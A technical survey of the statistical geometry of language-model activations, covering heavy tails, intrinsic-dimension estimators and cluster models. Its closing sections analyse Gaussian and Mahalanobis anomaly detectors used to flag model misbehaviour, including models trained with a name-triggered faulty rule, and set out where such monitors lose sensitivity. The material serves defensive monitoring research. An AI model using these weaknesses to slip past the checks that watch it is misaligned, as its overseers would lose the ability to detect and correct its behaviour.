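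This explains why heavy tails last better than it explains why they grow. In the same calculation, an excess kurtosis of 74 would fall to 0.17 after 20 layers that each added as much variance as the original coordinate had. For the tails to stay heavy, the later contributions must be small or heavy-tailed themselves. Massive activations satisfy both conditions, since early blocks write extreme values and most later blocks barely change them.

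The independence assumption is also doubtful. If 1% of inputs have every coordinate multiplied by ten, the coordinates take extreme values on the same inputs, so mixing them doesn't remove the heavy tails. Normalization before each layer equalizes the lengths of the vectors entering that layer, but not of those in the residual stream.

Ji and colleagues trained 24-layer language models with and without residual connections. In the standard model trained with AdamW, excess kurtosis kept growing during training. Using the KL Shampoo optimizer instead slowed the growth, but the final value was still high. In the model without residual connections, trained with KL Shampoo and a special initialization, excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout training and ended at 0.26 at layer 16. The two models trained with KL Shampoo differed greatly, so the optimizer alone can't explain the near-zero values.

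The table gives average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks at full precision and after quantization to 8-bit weights and 6-bit activations.

| Model | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, AdamW | 44.9% | 38.0% |
| Residual, KL Shampoo | 45.2% | 34.8% |
| No residual connections, KL Shampoo | 43.5% | 41.4% |

The model without residual connections was slightly worse at full precision but lost much less accuracy when quantized. The quantizer uses one scale for all of a layer's activations, so extreme values increase its error whether they come from a few coordinates or a few inputs. The accuracy figures therefore confirm that the tails of the pooled activations matter for compression, but not that a Gaussian fits poorly across inputs.

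### Gaussian entropy as an upper bound

Researchers sometimes use the determinant of the covariance matrix to estimate the volume that activations fill. The entropy h of a distribution with density p is the average of −ln p, and eʰ acts as an effective volume. For a uniform distribution over a region, eʰ equals the region's volume.

The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance matrix. Let p be any density with that covariance, and let q be the Gaussian density with the same mean and covariance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) under p, is never negative. Because ln q is quadratic, its average depends only on the mean and covariance, so it is the same under p as under q. The average of −ln q under q is the entropy h(q), so the divergence equals h(q) − h(p). This difference, called the negentropy, is zero only when p is Gaussian.

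A Gaussian fit can greatly overestimate the effective volume of activations. Suppose activations along one direction form two equally common clusters, at +10 and −10, each Gaussian with variance 1. The total variance is 1 + 10² = 101, so a single Gaussian fitted to both clusters has √101 ≈ 10 times the effective volume of one cluster. The clusters barely overlap, so their true effective volume is twice that of one cluster, and the fit overestimates it by a factor of about five. The fit also peaks at zero, where there are almost no activations. A mixture of two Gaussians would avoid both errors.

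These errors multiply across independent directions. Ten directions with the same two-cluster pattern would make the estimated volume about ten million times too large.

If the two clusters moved out to +20 and −20, the fitted volume would double, but the true entropy would stay the same. So a larger determinant at one layer than at another doesn't show that the activations there have higher entropy, unless the distributions at the two layers have similar shapes.

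### Predicting dead features in sparse autoencoders

Simon and colleagues measured kurtosis to explain errors in a formula that assumes Gaussian projections. The formula concerns sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, has a weight vector w, and in the simplest design the feature is active on an input x only if w·x is positive. A feature that is never active is called dead, and it wastes space in the dictionary.

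Before training, w is a random vector of length 1. The product w·x is the sum of a fixed shift w·μ, where μ is the mean activation, and a signal w·(x − μ) that varies with the input. By the argument for random directions above, the shift has variance |μ|²/d across features. The signal has a typical variance of T/d across inputs, where T is the total variance of the activations. A feature is dead if its shift is so negative that even the largest signal can't make the sum positive.

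For N Gaussian inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. With 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. The share of dead features is then

Φ(−C/γ), with γ = |μ|/√T.

The number of coordinates cancels out. The share of dead features approaches one half as γ grows, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. Across the 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured share.

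The formula predicted the rate of dead features to within 1% for layers with near-zero excess kurtosis, but its predictions were too high for layers with heavy tails. In some layers of ESM3 and the related ESM2-650M, the actual rate was 5–15% below the prediction, because rare inputs with very large signals activate features that Gaussian signals would never activate. Replacing 4.26 with 8, the largest signal typical of ESM3's layer 29, gives an estimate of the size of this effect.

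| γ | Dead if the largest signal is 4.26 standard deviations | Dead if it is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 34% | 21% |
| 15 | 39% | 30% |

The differences of 9 to 15 percentage points are about as large as the largest errors reported. The Gaussian assumption is wrong for these layers, but the formula is still useful because the death rate depends mainly on the size of the mean. Subtracting the mean almost eliminates this cause of dead features, whatever the tails look like.

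### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Tail errors matter much more when estimating a tail probability, such as the chance that a model produces a rare harmful output. If that output occurs once in a billion inputs, a sample of a million inputs will almost certainly contain no cases. An alternative is to fit a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and use its tail to estimate the chance of crossing the threshold for the harmful output.

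For the scale mixture, a Gaussian with the exact variance underestimated the probability of values beyond 4 by a factor of 90. The error can be even larger when the variance is estimated from a small sample. A sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare, high-variance ones. The fitted standard deviation would then be about 0.71, and the estimated probability of a value beyond 4 would be about 1 in 65 million, compared with a true probability of about 1 in 170. Nothing in such a sample would reveal the problem, because its histogram would be a good bell curve. If the tails were lighter than a Gaussian's, the estimate would be too high.

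Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested this kind of extrapolation in 2024 on next tokens that small transformers rarely choose. They fitted distributions to the models' logits, the scores from which a model chooses its next token, and compared the results with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for the resulting bias. Importance sampling performed best, followed by extrapolation and then ordinary sampling.

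## Clusters and curved surfaces that one covariance matrix hides

A covariance matrix doesn't show whether activations have heavy tails, form separate groups or lie on a curved surface. The three arrangements below have the same mean and covariance, so they have the same Gaussian fit.

| Arrangement in two dimensions | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian cloud | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
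| Circle of radius √2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Four points at (±1, ±1), equally common | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

A scatter plot would show the difference immediately. With thousands of coordinates, researchers need other methods.

### Variation within groups and between them

Suppose the activations fall into K groups. Group k holds a fraction π_k of them, with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, and δ_k is the offset of its mean from the overall mean. The total covariance is then

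Σ = (π₁Σ₁ + … + π_KΣ_K) + (π₁δ₁δ₁ᵀ + … + π_Kδ_Kδ_Kᵀ).

This extends the earlier split by text to groups of any size. The first bracket contains the covariance within groups, and the second contains the covariance of the group means. Grouping the four toy tokens by text put all the variance within groups. Suppose instead that (6, 5) and (5, 2) are nouns and (2, 1) and (3, 4) are verbs. The group means are (5.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 2.5), and half of the total variance is between groups. Σ is the same for both groupings, so it can't show which grouping matters, or whether any does.

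Groups in the data can raise or lower the effective dimension. K group means vary in at most K − 1 directions, so a few groups with distant means give a low effective dimension even if activations vary in many directions within each group. Many groups that vary in different directions give a high one. If 100 equally common groups share a mean, and each varies equally in 10 directions orthogonal to every other group's, the pooled participation ratio is 1,000, even though activations within any one group vary in only 10 directions.

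### Fitting many local Gaussians

A mixture of factor analysers describes such data with one Gaussian per group. The method dates from 1996, and Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. It treats an activation from group k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where z is a short list of independent standard normal numbers, W_k turns them into an offset from the group's centre, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. If Ψ is the diagonal covariance matrix of the noise, the group's covariance is W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ.

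A full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has 8.4 million distinct entries, while a W_k with 10 columns has 40,960. The largest mixtures had 32,000 groups and were trained on 100 million activations, an average of about 3,100 per group. That is fewer than the number of coordinates, so a full covariance matrix estimated from a group of that size would not be invertible.

The procedure has five steps:

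1. Run K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on a sample of 4 million activations, and use the cluster centres as the initial group means.
2. Give every group equal weight, random values for W_k and a noise variance of 1.
3. Adjust all the parameters by gradient descent to make the training activations as probable as possible under the mixture.
4. For a new activation, compute the probability that it came from each group.
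5. Describe the activation by its most probable groups and its position within each.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on residual-stream activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, taken at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth. Each mixture had roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 groups. Some groups were narrow, such as uses of the word "in", and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. The larger mixtures for Gemma consisted mainly of narrow groups, while Llama's groups stayed mostly broad.

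A mixture will divide any set of activations into groups, even if they lie on one smooth surface, so these groups may not be separate clusters. In a sample of 670 groups, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. Some groups may therefore be adjacent patches of one larger region.

The strongest evidence that the groups are useful comes from causal tests. These involve finding the part of an activation that represents a given variable, such as a place's continent, and altering that part to change the model's answer. The table compares the mixtures' accuracy with that of sparse autoencoders.

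| Variable | Gemma, mixture | Gemma, autoencoder | Llama, mixture | Llama, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| Language | 64.0 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 56.8 |
| Country | 60.0 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 57.6 |
| Position of the correct answer | 80.2 | 64.9 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The mixtures did better in all eight comparisons, though Shafran and colleagues trained them for this test on the benchmark's own training data, which may have helped. Ordinary PCA beat the mixture on answer position in Llama, with a score of 74.3. A supervised method scored about 92 on that variable in both models.

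Another test on Gemma used only the group centres. Accuracy for continent stayed at 86, but accuracy for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The model seems to represent continent mainly through differences between groups, and answer position partly through variation within them. Keeping only one of the two terms in the covariance formula would miss one of these variables.

Results were less uniform for steering, which changes activations to push the model's output towards a concept. Moving activations towards a group's centre scored about twice the median for steering with autoencoder features in Gemma, and about a third above that median in Llama, except at layer 8. Prompting the model worked better than either method, and adding groups did not consistently improve the results.

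Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of the mixture's decomposition was interpretable, weighting each part by its size, compared with 29% for autoencoders. This comparison is weaker evidence because the tests differed. A language model judged autoencoder features by whether an existing description matched the context, while people judged the mixture's local offsets by whether the activation's nearest neighbours within the group shared a concept.

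### A curve with a participation ratio of 100

Curvature can inflate an effective dimension even when there is only one group. For example, a closed curve in 100 dimensions can have coordinates cos(jt) and sin(jt) for j from 1 to 50, with t spread evenly from 0 to 2π. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because t alone determines every point.

Over a full cycle, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance ½, and no two coordinates are correlated. All 100 eigenvalues are therefore ½, so the participation ratio, effective rank and stable rank all equal 100.

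Every point on the curve is √50 ≈ 7.1 units from the mean, but the curve is about 1,300 units long, 29 times the circumference of a circle with that radius. It turns so often that it has equal variance in every direction. Samples from its Gaussian fit would also be about 7.1 units from the mean, so distance from the mean would barely distinguish them from points on the curve. With only the j = 1 terms, the curve is an ordinary circle, with a participation ratio of 2 and the same intrinsic dimension as the full curve.

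### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a milder version of such a curve in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters have appeared since the last line break.

They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal directions covered 95% of their variance. A single quantity, the character count, therefore occupied about six linear dimensions. The 95% applies only to the variance between the averages, not to that of the raw activations, because averaging removed the differences between tokens with the same count.

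Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a huge range of vector lengths. Giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in only a few dimensions, but it has to bend repeatedly to fit. In a toy version with five dimensions, this bending made the similarity between two points rise and fall as they moved apart along the curve.

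A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 (where 1 is perfect) despite the curvature, so an accurate linear prediction doesn't show that a quantity lies along a straight line.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses this curve. Removing the subspace that contains it had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the average vector for another count, only within the six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line.

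### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

Gurnee and colleagues could trace this curve because they knew which quantity to look for. When nobody knows the quantity, researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbouring activations. In d dimensions, the number of evenly spread points within distance r of a given point grows as r^d.

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ to the two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly out to distance r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. The ratio r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds a value u with probability u^(−d). *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) gives the resulting recipe:

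1. Compute the ratio u = r₂/r₁ for each of the n activations.
2. Sort the ratios and assign the j-th smallest the fraction F = j/n.
3. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln u, leaving out the largest ratio, for which 1 − F is zero.
4. Fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

Another version estimates the dimension as one divided by the average of ln u, so an average of 0.1 gives an estimate of 10. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so small errors in the distances matter much more in high dimensions.

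GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the k-th neighbour with the 2k-th. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, give the probability density of this ratio as

f(u) = d(u^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k, k) · u^(d(2k−1)+1)),

where B is the beta function, a standard normalizing factor. GRIDE chooses the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. Setting k = 1 gives TwoNN.

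The choice of k matters because noise dominates short distances and curvature distorts long ones. Suppose we sample the curve in 100 dimensions at 10,000 random points and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate. Without noise, a point's nearest neighbour is typically less than 0.1 away, but the noise alone separates two points by about 1.4. TwoNN would measure mostly noise and give an estimate far above the true dimension of 1. Comparing the 32nd and 64th neighbours gives about 1.3, because position along the curve accounts for most of the distance at that range. Beyond roughly the 200th neighbour, many parts of the curve are about equally far away and the estimate rises again.

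Cheng and colleagues handle this by trying several values of k and looking for a range in which the estimate is stable. The best k was usually around 32.

### The peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues applied GRIDE to last-token activations from five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, using samples of 10,000 sequences from three text collections. The estimated intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10, although the activations had 4,096 coordinates. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reports estimates of 1–3% of the number of coordinates for six smaller models, but describes the way the estimates vary across layers as an hourglass.

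Intrinsic dimension peaked in all five models that Cheng and colleagues studied. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the last layers was usually smaller. Chun and colleagues' corrected participation ratios for Llama 3 also rose towards the middle layers, so the pattern isn't specific to estimates based on neighbour distances.

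The main peak was much lower when the words were shuffled, and it was absent in untrained models. At this peak, classifiers using the activations became less accurate on sentence length, while their accuracy at detecting disrupted grammar or meaning approached its maximum. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models form an abstract representation of the text at this stage.

Across combinations of model and text, an earlier peak went with better next-token prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting depth and prediction error). The correlation between the peak's height and prediction error was weaker and not statistically significant. With only five models, other differences between them could explain either correlation.

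### Linear and nonlinear dimension can move in opposite directions

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) tested whether these estimates reflect how freely the parts of a sentence can combine. They generated 17-word sentences with one fixed structure, filling the slots from 12 categories of 50 words each. In the freest dataset, the word in each slot was chosen independently, giving 12 degrees of freedom. In the others, neighbouring words came in fixed groups of two, three or four, which left 6, 4 or 3 degrees of freedom. Individual words appeared equally often in every dataset.

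They compared TwoNN with a linear count, the 99% threshold count. Both were higher for datasets with more degrees of freedom, but they differed in other ways:

| Change | TwoNN estimate | Linear count |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model | stays around 10 | grows in proportion to width |
| Shuffled words | falls sharply | rises |

Lee and colleagues also compressed each dataset with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and used the compressed size to measure superficial complexity. In seven of nine models, the rank correlation between compressed size and the linear count was at least 0.86. The correlation between compressed size and the TwoNN estimate was between −0.36 and 0.05. They conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and nonlinear dimension reflects its meaning.

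Shuffling moves the two numbers in opposite directions, which is good evidence that they measure different things. The evidence that those things are form and meaning is weaker. A 99% threshold counts many weak directions, so the count could grow with width partly because small variations spread over whatever coordinates are available. Each correlation also covers only eight datasets, four of which are shuffled versions of the other four.

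### When the number of distinct words changes the result

Intrinsic dimension can also depend on how often each word appears in the sample. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, collected 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, varied the number of distinct nouns from 1 to 10,000, and measured the activation at the final noun.

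Activations for the same word in different contexts usually lie close together. With N passages and n distinct words, each word has m = N/n passages, so an activation has at most m − 1 neighbours with the same word. Osman and colleagues use k for the farther neighbour in GRIDE, which they compare with neighbour k/2. Once k reaches m, the farther neighbour must be a different word. This happens when the number of distinct words is

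n = N/k.

For N = 10,000 and k = 128, the switch begins at about 78 words and is complete at about 156, when neighbour 64 must also be a different word.

| Distinct nouns | Passages per noun | Neighbour 64 | Neighbour 128 | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | can be the same noun | can be the same noun | variation within a word |
| 100 | 100 | can be the same noun | must be another noun | a mixture |
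| 250 | 40 | must be another noun | must be another noun | variation between words |

The effect of adding nouns reversed at the predicted point at all six scales tested, from k = 16 to 512, and in all eight models. Adding nouns lowered the estimate below that point, because each noun had fewer passages, and raised it above that point until it levelled off.

For example, nouns in Qwen3-8B had a much higher estimated intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. The comparison was misleading because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions, with an average of under 4 passages per noun and about 230 per preposition. At k = 128, the noun estimate therefore described differences between words, while the preposition estimate mostly described one word in different contexts. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind with 400 passages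 per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

With 400 passages per word, both estimates describe variation within a word. The reversed result therefore shows that a preposition's activation varies in more ways with context than a noun's does, not that prepositions are more complex in general. The wider range of nouns, taken together, may still occupy more dimensions.

The formula assumes that a word's activations cluster together. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours shared its word, but in the last layers the share fell to 20–40% for the most diverse samples. Near the switch, this loss of clustering produced a sharp second peak in late layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. Cheng and colleagues' late peaks could have a similar cause, though natural text has no single switching point because some words are far more common than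 others. The mid-layer peak appeared both within and between words, which makes it more credible.

The number of distinct final words may also have affected Lee and colleagues' shuffling result. Their normal sentences always end in one of 50 job nouns, while a shuffled sentence can end in any of about 600 words. If Osman and colleagues' pattern extends to the two nearest neighbours, this increase alone would lower the TwoNN estimate. It can't explain the differences between Lee and colleagues' unshuffled datasets, which share the same final words. It also doesn't easily explain the drop that Cheng and colleagues found, because shuffling ordinary text leaves the frequencies of final words about the same.

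### Do the estimators measure intrinsic dimension at all?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the layer profiles can't show the true intrinsic dimension, even approximately. Their proof uses the fact that most network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor L.

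If a layer stretches distances by at most a factor L, points within distance r of x end up within distance Lr of x's new position. The ball of radius Lr around that position therefore holds at least as much of the data as the original ball of radius r. Intrinsic dimension describes how fast the share of the data in a ball shrinks as its radius approaches zero, and a fixed factor L makes no difference in that limit. The dimension therefore can't rise from one layer to the next, yet published estimates nearly always rise in the early layers.

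For image classifiers, this is a direct contradiction. Schulte and Rügamer also estimated the dimension separately for each class of image, and it still rose, so clustering by class doesn't explain the increase.

The proof applies less directly to language models because it covers a layer's complete output, while the profiles use only the last token's vector. Attention adds information from other tokens to that vector, so its dimension could rise without contradicting the theorem. Schulte and Rügamer argue separately that the intrinsic dimension of language model activations is exactly zero at every layer. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many finite texts, so the possible activations form a countable set of points rather than a continuous surface.

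Both arguments concern infinitely small distances, while TwoNN and GRIDE use the distances between sampled points, so their estimates can be far from the intrinsic dimension. The curve in 100 dimensions is an example. Mapping an ordinary circle onto it stretches distances by a factor of at most 207, so the map is Lipschitz and the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. But with only 20 random points, most pairs are 9 to 11 units apart, so most neighbour ratios are close to 1 and the estimated dimension is well above 1. More points would correct the estimate here, but nobody knows how many would be needed for a real model. Schulte and Rügamer also show that these estimators underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension increases.

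A dimension estimate can describe how activations are arranged at the distances sampled, even if it doesn't equal the number of coordinates of an underlying surface. Schulte and Rügamer studied what drives these estimates in three language models, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. In early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1. For example, adding 5 to distances of 1 and 2 reduces their ratio from 2 to 1.17. The entropy of the eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank, rose and fell across layers much as the GRIDE estimate did. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how variance is spread over linear directions.

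That suggestion is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' shuffling experiment, in which the linear count rose while the TwoNN estimate fell. The conflict may arise because the linear count's 99% threshold depends more on low-variance directions than the effective rank's entropy does. Computing the effective rank and the GRIDE estimate on the same normal and shuffled texts, with the same number of distinct final words, would help resolve the conflict.

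## Distance from a Gaussian fit as a test for unusual inputs

Many detectors of unusual inputs fit a Gaussian to a model's activations on trusted inputs and flag a new input if its activation is too far from the mean. The method needs no examples of the behaviour it is meant to catch, which is useful when developers don't know how a model might misbehave. However, clusters, curvature and heavy tails in the activations all make the Gaussian fit inaccurate.

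### The procedure

The usual score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = o₁²/λ₁ + … + o_d²/λ_d,

where oᵢ is the offset of activation x from the mean along principal direction i, and λᵢ is the variance in that direction. The toy tokens (6, 5) and (5, 2), which have equal Mahalanobis distances, both have D² = 2.

A detector based on this score takes five steps:

1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record the activations at one layer.
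2. Compute their mean and covariance matrix.
3. Compute D² for further trusted inputs that step 2 didn't use.
4. Set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores, such as the 99th.
5. Flag any new input whose score exceeds the threshold.

### Why the covariance needs correcting before inversion

Inverting the covariance matrix turns its smallest eigenvalues into the largest weights. As shown earlier, small samples make those eigenvalues too small, so the score exaggerates offsets in the directions where the estimate is worst. For Gaussian data with d coordinates and n samples, the activations used for the fit have an average D² of about d, but new activations from the same distribution average about d/(1 − d/n). The table gives both averages for 4,096 coordinates.

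| Activations used for the fit | Their average D² | Average D² of new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 8,195 |
| 40,960 | 4,096 | 4,551 |
| 409,600 | 4,096 | 4,137 |

A threshold set using the activations the Gaussian was fitted to would therefore flag many ordinary inputs. This may have happened in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), where Mahalanobis distance detected unusual robot trajectories most accurately but tended to overfit the calibration data.

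With fewer samples than coordinates, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Ignoring the directions of zero variance makes the calculation possible, but gives every activation used for the fit the same score, however unusual it is. With 200 activations, that score is D² = 199. Adding a tiny constant to every eigenvalue instead makes the score of a new activation depend almost entirely on how far it lies outside the directions that the 200 samples span.

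Shrinkage is a more careful version of adding a constant. It replaces Σ with

(1 − α)Σ + α(T/d)I,

where T is the total variance, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. This pulls every eigenvalue towards the average, T/d. If the average is 1 and α is 0.1, an eigenvalue of 0.001 becomes about 0.101, and an offset of 0.1 in that direction contributes 0.1 to D² instead of 10. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance estimate.

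Another option is to keep only the leading principal directions, whose variances are easier to estimate, but the detector then misses anything unusual in the others. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the clearest anomalies appear in coordinates with little ordinary variation. Its detector measures how the last token's vector changes from each layer to the next and divides each coordinate of the change by its own standard deviation. This ignores correlations between coordinates, so it needs far fewer samples. The detector then combines the scores from all layers using their covariance, estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. This covariance is easier to estimate because there are only dozens of layers.

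Ignoring correlations makes the score depend on the choice of coordinates. Both coordinates in the toy example have variance 2.5, so this simplified score is 3.2 for (6, 5) and 0.8 for (5, 2), although D² is 2 for both. The full Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under any invertible linear map, such as a rotation, applied to all the activations.

### Where the Gaussian assumption enters

Computing a Mahalanobis distance does not require assuming that the activations are Gaussian, but the assumption matters when the squared distance, D², is used to judge how rare an activation is. For a Gaussian with known mean and covariance, D² is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, where d is the number of coordinates. It has mean d and variance 2d, so with 4,096 coordinates the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 91.

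That range is very narrow. An activation that lies 5% farther from the mean in every direction has a D² of 1.05² × 4,096 ≈ 4,516, which is 4.6 standard deviations above average. Under the Gaussian, only three or four in a million activations would be that far out. But real activations often differ by 5% in their distance from the mean for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour.

Suppose these distances have a standard deviation of 5% across ordinary inputs. Under the Gaussian, a threshold of 4,381 should flag one input in 1,000, but it would flag about a quarter of ordinary inputs. Setting the threshold on held-out trusted inputs would raise it to about 5,500 and restore the intended rate.

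The higher threshold makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose an unusual input shifts the activation enough to add 1,000 to D². If all ordinary activations were equally far from the mean, the detector would catch nearly every such input with the lower threshold. With the 5% variation and the higher threshold, it would catch fewer than one in five. Many ordinary inputs would then score higher than the unusual ones, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

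### Scaling activations to the same length

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the length of activation vectors can distort this test in image classifiers. The standard detector uses the layer just before the output and estimates a separate mean for each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. An image's score is its distance from the nearest class mean. If a class were Gaussian, nearly all its vectors would have similar lengths, but in some models the lengths varied far more than that. In one of these models, images with long vectors got high scores and images with short vectors got low ones, whether or not the images were unusual. Plain black images could pass as normal because they produced short vectors.

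To fix this, they scale every vector to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance, and scale each new vector the same way. They tested this on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, using five sets of unusual images. The table gives the share of unusual images that the detector accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ones, so lower is better.

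| Classifier | Original vectors | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| SwinV2-B-In21k | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet50-supcon | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B16-In21k-augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Scaling helped 41 of the 44 models. ResNet50-supcon improved by far the most, but the others still gained 6.6 percentage points on average. In two of the three models that got worse, vector lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts. Together with the gains elsewhere, this is good evidence that variation in length was the problem. Scaling also made the class covariances more similar in most models, so some of the gain may come from that.

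Dividing activations by their length may help less in language models, where activations often share a large mean, because length is measured from the origin and D² from the mean. Suppose the mean has length 3, and two activations lie at distances of 1 and 1.05 from it, in directions perpendicular to the mean. Their lengths are 3.16 and 3.18, so dividing by length leaves most of the 5% difference in their distances from the mean. Subtracting the mean first would avoid this. Dividing by length also hides any anomaly that changes only the length.

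### Subtracting a background distance

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes another repair, relative Mahalanobis distance. This method fits a second Gaussian to the training data without class labels, then subtracts an input's distance to this background Gaussian from its original Mahalanobis distance. For language models, researchers usually fit the background Gaussian to a broad collection of text, so the result depends on which collection they choose.

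Subtraction helps when most directions vary in the same way in both sets. Suppose the trusted and background activations have the same mean, and the same variance in 4,086 of 4,096 directions, but the background varies much more in the other ten. If an anomaly in those ten directions adds 50 to D², its original score is 0.6 standard deviations above average. After subtraction, the shared directions cancel, and its score is about 11 standard deviations above average.

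The weakness of the relative score is that it can be low for an input far from both sets. Subtraction alone also brought little benefit in Müller and Hein's image results, lowering the average share of unusual images accepted from 42.5% with the original distance to 41.8%.

### Scores for data with outliers or clusters

The minimum covariance determinant, described earlier, prevents a few extreme trusted inputs from inflating the covariance and hiding real anomalies. It needs more samples than coordinates, so one version first reduces the number of dimensions with kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of PCA.

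A robust covariance still describes a single ellipsoid, which is a problem if the trusted activations form clusters. In the earlier example with clusters at +10 and −10, a new activation at 0 would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most normal score possible, although trusted activations almost never occur there. Two other methods can detect it:

- The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the trusted activations are around a new activation with how densely packed they are around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much larger value means that the new activation is unusually isolated.
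- A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns an invertible map from activations to a simple distribution. The map gives a probability density for any new activation, and a low density indicates an anomaly.

The local outlier factor and a flow both need more computation or more choices than a Gaussian fit. The first requires storing the trusted activations and choosing the number of neighbours, and the second requires training.

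### The test on "quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared several of these scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, sentiment and geography. A detector had to recognize when the model was using the faulty rule.

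The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used difficult questions with 12 new names of each kind, so the detector couldn't succeed just by recognizing the name Alice. On most tasks, detection was worse with this design than with a single name of each kind. The table gives the mean AUROC for detectors fitted only to trusted activations.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
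|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Density from a normalizing flow | not reported | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output | not reported | 0.737 |

The more flexible scores brought little or no improvement. The flow's density did much worse than a plain Gaussian fit, possibly because Johnston and colleagues trained it on the original model rather than the quirky version. A simplified relative Mahalanobis distance also performed poorly in preliminary trials.

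Performance depended much more on the task. For Llama, the average over detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five. This is partly because Llama never properly learned the faulty rule on some of those five. But it did learn the rule for sentiment and city populations, and detection was poor there too.

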